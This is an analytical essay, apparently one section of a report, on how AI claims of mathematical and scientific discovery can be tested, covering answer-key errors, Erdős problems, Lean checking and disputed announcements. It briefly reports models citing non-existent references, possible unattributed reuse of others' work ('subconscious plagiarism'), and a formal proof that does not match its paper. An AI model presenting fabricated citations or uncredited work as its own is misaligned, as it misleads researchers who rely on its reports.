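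Some specialists had used AI tools while solving their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked through those conversations. They also describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" work, which extends an existing result using known techniques.

### When the answer key is wrong

GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have made several more mistakes. Chandra and colleagues consulted the specialists who had supplied those problems and found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right. It still missed one problem, which no other agent solved either. That problem asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and its intended solution depends on a loose reading of the question's terms.

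People have a reason to recheck the answer key when a system's answer differs from it, but not when the two match, so an error in both would go unnoticed. A wrong key can still be useful. If a system gives the same wrong answer as a sealed key, and the error is not one people would naturally make, the tester should suspect a leak.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found faulty answer keys and graders on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* Physicists in this Yale-led audit reviewed six existing benchmarks and, on four of them, examined the 250 questions for which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol.

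| Reason for the rejection | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question or its reference answer was faulty | 143 |
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 95 |
| The model was wrong | 12 |

The other two benchmarks add 58 errors, and the model made seven of them. One grader gave no credit for the rope tension $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because its answer key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same value.

The figure of 12 in 250, which led press reports such as The News' *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, comes from an audit that covered only the questions in these four benchmarks that the model had failed every time. It doesn't mean that the model was almost always right. On the physics questions that remained from one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol still got 21% of attempts wrong. The auditors also did not check the four benchmarks for the opposite fault, wrong answers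 that a grader had accepted.

The CritPt benchmark keeps its official solutions permanently private. GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32.3% on its 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues had physicists derive their own answers to 56 of the challenges, and the model scored 82.6% against those answers with the questions' original wording. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the audit used fewer challenges and a different grader. But outsiders cannot find out which answer key is wrong without seeing the official solutions. First Proof avoids this problem by publishing its proofs and referee reports after each round.

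### What the contributors could already do

If nothing leaked, a correct reply to a sealed question proves that the system did not copy the sealed answer, but it can't show that the system has gone beyond people, because at least one person already knew the answer. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics", but the problems were new only in the sense that they were not on the public record. The contributors' effort ranged from a few hours to several months. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a leading specialist would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem among the 50 in physics.

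The problems are also easier because their contributors have already solved them. First Proof's length limits guarantee that each problem has a reasonably short proof, and the first-round prompts stated that each question had an answer.

A system sometimes proves more than the sealed answer contains. One problem in First Proof's second round asked for which probabilities $p$ a certain inequality about weighted random sums always holds. The contributors' new argument covered only values up to $10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for every $p = 2/k$ with $k$ at least 6, which includes 2/7, and the referees described that result as apparently new. But it missed the connection with a well-known conjecture that had given the contributors their answer. The referees could credit the new result because they judged the argument itself instead of comparing it with a key.

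Evidence of such additions is much rarer than evidence from sealed problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the physics problems with internet access, but it solved an average of 14.0% of the 82 unresolved questions in *OpenProblemBench* (2026).

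## Open problems that no human has solved

People had already solved every problem in First Proof. If a tester instead asks a question that nobody has answered, a correct reply is a discovery. But the tester has no answer key and must confirm that the question is open, which has sometimes taken longer than checking the answer.

AI companies have announced many solutions to open problems. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, objects in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that most of the public evidence did not come from controlled conditions. People announce successes and leave out failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts the system made, how much people helped it, or how close earlier publications came to the answer. A tester who chooses the open problems in advance and reports every result at least lets readers see the failures.

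### Scoring an answer without a key

Many of these problems come from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed well over a thousand. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects and numbers them at erdosproblems.com. Problem 1 concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. In these two examples, the largest number is 8/16 and 7/16 of $2^n$, respectively.

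A program can check {3, 5, 6, 7} by computing the sums of all 16 selections, including the empty one. This kind of verifier suits problems whose solution is a single object that is hard to find but easy to check. Two collections of open problems, HorizonMath and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, rely on it. But no single set of numbers could settle Erdős's conjecture, because a disproof has to show that for every fraction, however small, some set falls below it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems likewise ask for a proof of a general statement, which checking one object cannot provide.

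Such a check also cannot show that the object does not exist. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the problems in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* have no solution of the required form, so no system could score 100%. Passing the check may also not prove that an answer is correct. HorizonMath accepts a formula if its value matches a known number to high precision, and relies on a language model to reject answers that merely write out the number. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution counts toward that benchmark's headline score only after a mathematician confirms it.

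General statements need a formal proof. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. The tester states a conjecture in Lean, and the system has to prove or disprove it. This excludes questions that mathematicians cannot yet state with the definitions in Lean's library. Questions without a yes-or-no answer have to be reworded. For example, mathematicians don't know the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. They do know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so Epoch turned the problem into three conjectures, one for each number. A system also gets no credit for partial insight, such as a proof that the conjecture would imply another famous one.

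A system can also find a correct proof and fail to write it in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, for example, is 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), others needed 1.2 million lines to formalise it, mainly because it cites a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library.

Expert reviewers can judge answers to questions that nobody has formalised, as First Proof's referees did, but they can't judge answers in large numbers, and they sometimes disagree. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), five mathematicians graded an AI system's solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it. The fifth rejected it because one important step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without details, and discussion did not resolve the disagreement. A later project, *LeanMarathon* (2026),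 produced a machine-checked proof covering the problem.

### Unanswered questions from the web

The broadest set of unsolved questions, *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses language models to screen answers before experts review them. Its questions come from about three million unanswered ones on 80 sites of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The researchers kept questions that were at least two years old and had many views and votes but no answers. Language models removed those that were unclear or looked too easy, and human reviewers chose the final 500. Most are scientific or technical, but some concern history, films or science fiction.

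Nie and colleagues screened the answers by having language models check each one for factual and logical errors and for whether it addressed the question. They first tried several versions of this screen on exam questions with known answers. In the most reliable version, 40% of the answers that passed were correct, and the screen rejected about three-quarters of all correct answers. Changing the screen could also change which model ranked first.

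The best model's answers passed the screen on 15% of the 500 unsolved questions. Across all the models, 144 questions had an answer that passed. People checked 91 of these and confirmed 10, or 11%. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist. Among the checked questions, trusting the screen would have meant counting about nine times as many successes as people confirmed. The models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but any tester who uses one model to grade another on unsolved questions runs the same risk.

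The ten confirmed answers may not all be discoveries either. A question can go unanswered on Stack Exchange even though someone has answered it elsewhere. Some of the science fiction questions describe part of a book's plot and ask for its title, which the book's author knows. A model that names the book has helped the person who asked, but it has probably retrieved the answer.

### Open, or not yet looked up

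Mathematicians' own lists of open problems can also include problems that someone has already solved. Feng and colleagues quote Bloom's website, where "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and scattered his problems among them. Other people have solved some of those problems without knowing that Erdős had posed them.

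In October 2025, GPT-5 received credit for solving ten Erdős problems that the website listed as open, but it had found existing papers that solved them. Scientific American reports that this began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney entered one of the problems into ChatGPT, which gave him a reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to look for others. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) correctly describes the results as published solutions that the model had located. This was retrieval, though it was useful because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved.

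A second false alarm followed two months later. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto posted a proof of problem 333 early on Christmas morning. He and his friend Liam Price had obtained the proof from a language model, and Barreto believed 333 was the first Erdős problem a model had solved by itself before any human. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

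Here the model produced a proof instead of a reference. As with any question already answered in the published literature, the proof alone cannot show whether the model recalled Erdős's argument or rediscovered it.

### Seven hundred problems and four new answers

Google DeepMind had already run a much larger test in December 2025. Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia, a research system built on the Gemini model, all 700 problems that the website then listed as open. The system checked its own answers and marked 212 as potentially correct. People examined these and reached a definite verdict on 200.

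| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers the system marked as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers people could definitely grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one. Some problem statements contained copying errors. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia chose the wrong one. The website had copied problem 75 accurately, but Erdős himself had misstated it. A formal proof would not have caught this, because Lean only checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is given.

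Nine of the remaining 13 answers were already in the literature. Aletheia found published solutions to five of the problems. For the other four, it produced its own correct solutions, and people later found earlier ones. Feng and colleagues call these four independent rediscoveries because the record of Aletheia's reasoning showed no sign that it had copied the published solutions. They acknowledge that this record can't rule out the use of something learned in training, and they warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces other people's work without attribution.

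Problem 397 shows how hard an earlier solution can be to find. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same one with help from Aristotle, Harmonic's proof-writing system. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 test that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search for papers about Erdős would not have found the exam question. But such questions are common in the text that models learn from, so both models may have recalled the answer.

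Feng and colleagues describe the literature search as the longest and hardest part of the project. They once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they searched further, consulted outside experts and published their results. Every reduction was due to earlier work found in the literature, not to a mathematical error. A later survey, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), still gives an earlier count of five new solutions and eight old ones.

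A tester who trusted the website's label would have credited Aletheia with 13 discoveries instead of four. People had not necessarily solved most of the 700 problems, since the ones a system can solve are likely to be easier than the rest, and so people are more likely to have solved them already. A tester who checked a random sample of the list for earlier solutions would therefore underestimate how often people had already solved the problems the system solved.

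### New proofs by known methods

The first widely accepted new solution came in January 2026. Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, a divisibility problem, and checked the proof with Aristotle. Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously" and knew of no earlier solution, but people had found similar results with similar proofs. Barreto stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments. It seems to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

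This is synthesis, but the step was short. The four new solutions from the DeepMind sweep were also modest. Problem 652 followed immediately from published results. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four would merit a research paper on its own and that some are at the level of student exercises. They find it plausible that people found all four solutions years ago and didn't think them worth publishing. The solutions would still count as new by Swanson and Smalheiser's standard, which depends only on what had been published.

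Barreto and Price also noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. A tester who labels a problem as open may underestimate a model. Removing the label is fairly harmless, but telling the model that a short proof exists would give it information that no researcher has.

In May 2026, another DeepMind team reported that its system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems with formal proofs, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Lean can guarantee that all nine proofs are correct, but someone still has to decide how many problems they solve. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were statements from seven problems, because the list had split some problems into parts and included variants. The system clearly solved four of the seven. Whether it solved a fifth depends on how one reads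 the word "density". The other two remain open, since the system proved two of three parts of one and only a variant of the other.

The unit distance result, announced the same month, was far more important. Erdős had posed the problem in 1946, and mathematicians generally believed his conjecture. The disproof used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to this problem before. Nine leading mathematicians published comments on the proof. One, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. Neglect cannot explain why this problem had stayed open. But OpenAI chose which result to announce, so the announcement gives no success rate.

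### The public record

Tao started a public wiki that tracks what AI systems have contributed to the Erdős problems. Scientific American cites the wiki in reporting that AI tools helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved after October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. Quanta Magazine counted 565 solved problems and 652 open in August 2026, compared with 483 solved out of 1,179 when Feng and colleagues wrote early that year. An independent tracker, *Erdős problems in the AI era*, shows the solved share rising from 35.5% at its first snapshot to 47.2%.

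These totals mix old papers with new proofs and AI work with human work, so they can't measure synthesis. They also lag behind the number of claimed proofs. Tao notes that the website has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, and that there are a substantial number that no expert has offered to check and vouch for. In several cases, the submitters said they were not qualified to judge the proofs.

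### Sixty-eight harder problems

Epoch designed *FrontierMath Erdős*, released in September 2026, to avoid several of these difficulties. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open. Each had to be important enough for a human solution to deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Many specialists have worked on most of them for decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely than it was for problem 397. Contributors to a public library had already written 50 of the conjectures in Lean. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the translations.

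Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 or 72 hours. It had no internet access, but could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A program called Comparator accepted a proof only if it established exactly the original statement, added no new assumptions and passed Lean's central checker.

| Model | Solved |
|---|---|
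| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 |

Epoch's further attempts with Astra suggest that it was stronger than the other models. Under varying conditions and often with larger budgets, Astra solved problem 74 in all six completed attempts and problem 126 in all four. Models of similar ability would probably have solved at least one of those two problems, but none of the others did. Each other model's failure on all 68 problems would not show this by itself, because a model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would fail all 68 about one time in eight.

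Astra solved three more problems in the further attempts, including a disproof of problem 1. This brought its total to five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. It solved two of the five, problems 548 and 571, in only one of three attempts each. Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems without solving any, so most of them seem to be well beyond this model at these budgets.

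By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the large collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Because later models could recall these solutions, Epoch plans to drop any problem solved before a model's cutoff and compare the models on the rest. Those problems will be harder on average, so a later model's score on them will not be comparable with Astra's original 3%.

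### How new the arguments were

Some of the five solutions are surprising, including the one to problem 126. The problem concerns the number of primes that divide at least one sum of two different members of a set of $n$ whole numbers. For example, the set {1, 2, 4} gives the sums 3, 5 and 6, and so the primes 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that the number of primes grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, and Erdős later asked for any improvement on that rate. Astra used elementary methods to prove that it grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, far more than he asked for. Its four successful attempts seem to contain three distinct arguments.

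Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, has a proof short enough to outline. A *graph* is a set of points with some pairs joined by edges, and a *tree* is a connected graph without closed loops. The conjecture, from 1962, is that a graph with $n$ points and more than $\frac{k-2}{2}n$ edges contains every tree with $k$ points, for any $k$ up to $n$. Astra's proof puts the graph's points in every possible order and, in each order, counts the later points that share an edge with the first one. If the graph has $m$ edges, the total is $2m(n-1)!$. An argument by induction shows that if the graph does not contain a particular tree with $k$ points, the total is at most $(k-2)\,n!$. Therefore

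$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n!, \quad\text{which gives}\quad m \le \frac{k-2}{2}\,n$$

A graph with more edges than this must contain the tree.

Mathematicians often count something in two ways, and induction is one of their oldest methods. Nobody had combined them like this in more than 60 years, so the proof is strong evidence of synthesis. It is less clear whether the proof contains a new kind of idea, which Gangloff regards as the limit of current systems. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. They consider the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five and say that mathematicians will need time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

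A problem's age and fame are therefore imperfect guides to how large a step a system took in solving it. They make it unlikely that a published solution already existed, but someone still has to compare the proof with earlier work to find out how much of the argument is new. Lean can't help with this, because its checker accepts any valid proof, whether copied or original.

### Counting the failures

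AI's apparent success rate on open problems can depend heavily on which problems are counted. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviews papers in which AI made a substantial contribution and lists 717 open problems named in them. It classifies 510 of these, or 71%, as fully resolved. Researchers write such papers mostly when something has worked, so we can infer almost nothing from this share about a system's chance of solving a new problem. By contrast, Astra's official rate on Bloom's list was 3%.

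Larger trials fall between these figures. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system solved about 200 of roughly 3,800 open problems taken from recent papers, or 5%. Four of the solved problems came from papers accepted at a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and those papers' authors confirmed the answers. Asking the people who posed a question is a good check, since they are likely to know of any earlier solution. But a question at the end of a recent paper may be open only because nobody has worked on it for long. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October collection contains 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the trials differ too much in how hard the problems were and how the answers were checked.

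Even a complete count leaves the cause of each failure uncertain. In the DeepMind sweep, no one examined the 488 answers that Aletheia had not marked as potentially correct, and some of those may have been right. On *FrontierMath Erdős*, a model may have found a proof but run out of money while writing it in Lean. A few conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case every system will fail.

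### What these problems leave out

The Erdős problems come mainly from number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and graph theory, where language models have done unusually well. A system that solves them may do worse in areas that need long chains of specialised definitions. Outside mathematics, checking an answer usually takes an experiment, as it did for Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis. UQ's questions extend beyond mathematics, but its screening is unreliable and its human review is slow.

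A list of problems also supplies the questions, so a system could solve all 68 conjectures without ever proposing one worth solving. Erdős was as famous for asking questions as for answering them. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his research, finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

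## Discoveries claimed after the event

Most claims that an AI system has discovered something are made after a company or research team gets a result, rather than through a planned test. Outsiders then have to work out how much the system contributed. They can ask what people gave the system, what it added, who has checked the result, and what others already knew. In several recent cases, the knowledge that mattered most was unpublished, in researchers' drafts and their conversations with AI models.

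### A formula for gluons

In February 2026 four physicists and an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, released a paper titled *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists calculate the probability of an interaction from its amplitude. In a single-minus amplitude, one gluon has the opposite helicity (direction of spin relative to motion) from all the others. Physicists had often presumed that these amplitudes were zero.

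Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara suspected otherwise before any model was involved, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* Guevara had worked out an extremely complicated expression for the amplitudes, but the three could not simplify it. Strominger took the problem to OpenAI at the invitation of a former student, Alex Lupsasca, who works there. He chose it because physicists understood it well enough to state it clearly but had not solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a stronger internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week working through the solution and checking it by hand.

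A leak is unlikely here. The team had given the expression to ChatGPT the previous spring, so the question could have reached OpenAI, but nobody had the answer yet. The older model also failed, which suggests that the expression alone did not make the answer easy to find.

The models found a formula and a proof that three specialists had tried and failed to find, which is good evidence of synthesis if no earlier source contained them. But people had supplied both the conjecture and the expression to simplify, so Lupsasca gives the models too much credit in calling the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "that is done by an AI".

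Lupsasca's own experience shows why that condition needs checking. He had been stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars, and a ChatGPT model solved it in 11 minutes using an identity from an obscure Norwegian mathematics journal of the 1950s. Applying an old identity to a new equation is synthesis, but a physicist who did not know the journal might have credited the model with inventing the identity too. Weil had made a similar mistake in October 2025, when he announced GPT-5's ten supposed solutions to Erdős problems, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports.

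The hand check of the gluon proof was also not independent, because co-authors did it. Strominger is unsure how much time the models saved, and says the team might have found the trick the next day or never.

### An enzyme system and four years of unpublished work

In the gluon case, people had the question but not the answer. In a dispute over an enzyme system, another group says it already had the answer and had given it to the model.

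In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 copies of Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. One copy noticed an unusual arrangement in viruses that infect bacteria, with a run of short DNA repeats beside two genes. One gene was for a known enzyme and the other for a protein that nobody had characterised. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

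The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, and Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims that Claude appears to have been the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system.

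Anyone with the sequences can check that these features occur together. ART's function is unknown. Anthropic's scientists ran the experiments themselves and say early results suggest that ART could be programmable, like CRISPR. Other scientists had not reviewed the work when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic released remarks by Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, who said that the finding "merits further investigation".

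Within days, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen challenged the claim, in a New York Times report also published in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He said his group had studied the same system for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denied that Claude's finding came from the group's work.

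This dispute is partly about priority. If the Copenhagen group had already recognised the same features, ART was not a discovery in the sense used here, because people already knew the result. It would still have been new to the published record. In that case, it was retrieval if the group's findings had reached the copies of Claude that searched the database, and rediscovery otherwise.

Telling a model something in a conversation doesn't by itself change the model. The findings could have reached the later search only if Anthropic had trained a model on those conversations or if the agents could open stored copies of them. Anthropic's records could settle this, but outsiders can't inspect them, so an experiment would be more convincing than a denial. Anthropic could give the same database and instructions to a model that finished training before the group's first conversation. If that model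 also picked out the repeats, a leak wouldn't be needed to explain the result. Anthropic could also ask the newer model about such systems without giving it the database, as in the no-evidence baseline.

The overlap itself is weak evidence of a leak, because repeats like those of CRISPR would interest any specialist who saw them. Two groups would be unlikely to arrive at the same system by luck, since someone who picked 20 of 200,000 genes at random would include any particular gene only once in 10,000 attempts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Penadés had the same worry about a leak when Google's AI co-scientist gave him his own unpublished answer.

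### Navier–Stokes and the drafts in Codex

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, or develop a *singularity*, in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each problem. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that such a flow can develop a singularity. The effort involved roughly 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*.

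OpenAI had begun only a week earlier, after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium problems. It later traced the rumour to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The two had made slow progress for close to a year, then sped up from mid-August with help from both companies' models. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted that they had proved a related result for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Friction tends to smooth a flow, so a breakdown without it does not settle the Navier–Stokes problem, but the method is a natural place to start on that problem.

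The rumour gave at least the people who directed the model a hint that a solution was within reach. Most people who have worked on a Millennium problem had no way of knowing that. Buckmaster raised the more serious possibility that the model had trained on, or had access to, the sessions in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where he and Alpöge had kept drafts. He says he got no clear answer when he asked about training. OpenAI denies that the model drew on his unpublished work and says that it did not access the pair's user data while pursuing the proof. The second statement does not cover what the model might have learned before the effort began.

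How much a leak could have helped depends on what was in the drafts. If they covered only the Euler equations, the model would still have had to deal with friction, and its proof would contain some synthesis even if everything in the drafts had leaked. If they also contained ideas for Navier–Stokes, the remaining step could have been much smaller.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the mathematicians it asked believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it. OpenAI had also supplied a proof in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed on 6 October that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found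 two distinct proofs.

If so, the computer check supports the theorem but not the written argument, which only human readers have checked. To judge how far the model went beyond Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, a reader has to compare both arguments with their work. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

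### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. They included advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium problems. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that the advance on the Riemann hypothesis would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

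Understanding AI counts 706 results in the collection, while Leech and colleagues counted 372. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Nobody appears to have published a count of the results outsiders have since confirmed. Lean can speed up the search for errors but not the search for earlier work. In DeepMind's project on the Erdős problems, searching for earlier work ruled out 9 of 13 apparent discoveries. The share could be very different in this collection, but someone has to search for earlier work on each result before calling it a discovery.

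Outsiders can check even less of OpenAI's claim, made on 26 October, that its model had solved part of another Millennium problem. OpenAI said the model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so the claim is very weak evidence until the committee releases the proof.

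### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, every number at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the conjecture. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper.

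The code received far more checking than the Navier–Stokes proof had. The day after its release, the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They describe four checks:

| What could have gone wrong | How the communities checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement might not express the hypothesis | Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted |
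| The code might be incomplete or broken | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| The code might prove an easier theorem | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof might exploit a fault in Lean | Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it |

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). With an extra axiom, the proof could have assumed the difficult part. The code for the organisation Axiom Math's extension to other zeta functions, announced on 29 November, relied on three further axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that someone still has to confirm that these axioms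 match the published theorems they stand for.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter version by computer. His written explanation ran to 265 pages and was still incomplete, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). At the end of November nobody had finished an independent human review. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute will consider a prize only after publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance, and its president says it wrote the rules "in a pre-AI era".

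Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so the new part was the proof. Alpöge supplied much of it. He describes the argument as descended from Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler analogue of the problem, and says he steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in an easier setting. From there, by his account, Claude outpaced him and used mathematics he had not mastered. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

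The proof is therefore strong evidence of synthesis by Alpöge and Claude together, and weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. A tester could learn more by giving the model only the literature published before Alpöge began, and by giving his starting ideas to other number theorists working without Claude. Knowing how many other starting points had failed would also help.

On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished 900-page proof of his own. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without credit, and had shown it to other mathematicians months before. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, calls the proof credible and without major gaps, and says that its approach is completely different. A leak of Masullo's work would therefore not explain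 Alpöge's proof. But if Masullo's proof is right and he had completed the essential argument first, a human had already proved the result, and Claude's contribution was a new way to prove it.

### New answers from old records

Mathematicians can at least point to a new argument, but in historical research a system may find a new answer entirely from old records. The historian Mark Humphries has reported that a model identified the author of an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. If the model is right and nobody had named the author before, this is a discovery, and it is also synthesis, as Swanson's hypothesis was. Historians have no equivalent of Lean, so they would have to test the attribution against further evidence, such as signed work in the same hand. They would also have to search catalogues and sale records, some of which may never have been online, for an earlier attribution.

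The result of such a search can depend on the searchers' task. A reviewer asked whether an idea seems new will probably say yes if they don't know its source. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi instead asked experts to look for the sources of research proposals that language models had written. The experts traced a substantial minority to existing work that the proposals did not credit. People told to look for similarities may find too many, since most research resembles some earlier work. Giving the experts an unlabeled mix of human and model proposals would show how much of the overlap is ordinary.

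### Changes in the rate of discovery

The public hears of these cases because somebody chose to announce them. For *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR, which measures what AI systems can do, instead collected counts of discoveries by people or AI systems in several fields and looked for a change in the rate around January 2026. If AI leads to many discoveries that would not otherwise have happened, the total should rise even when nobody discloses that AI helped. This method also doesn't require a record of failures, since they add nothing to the total.

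The clearest rise is in reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. The rates in this table are calculated as if reports will continue at the same pace for the rest of the year.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Yearly rate, compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, perhaps 27 |
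| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

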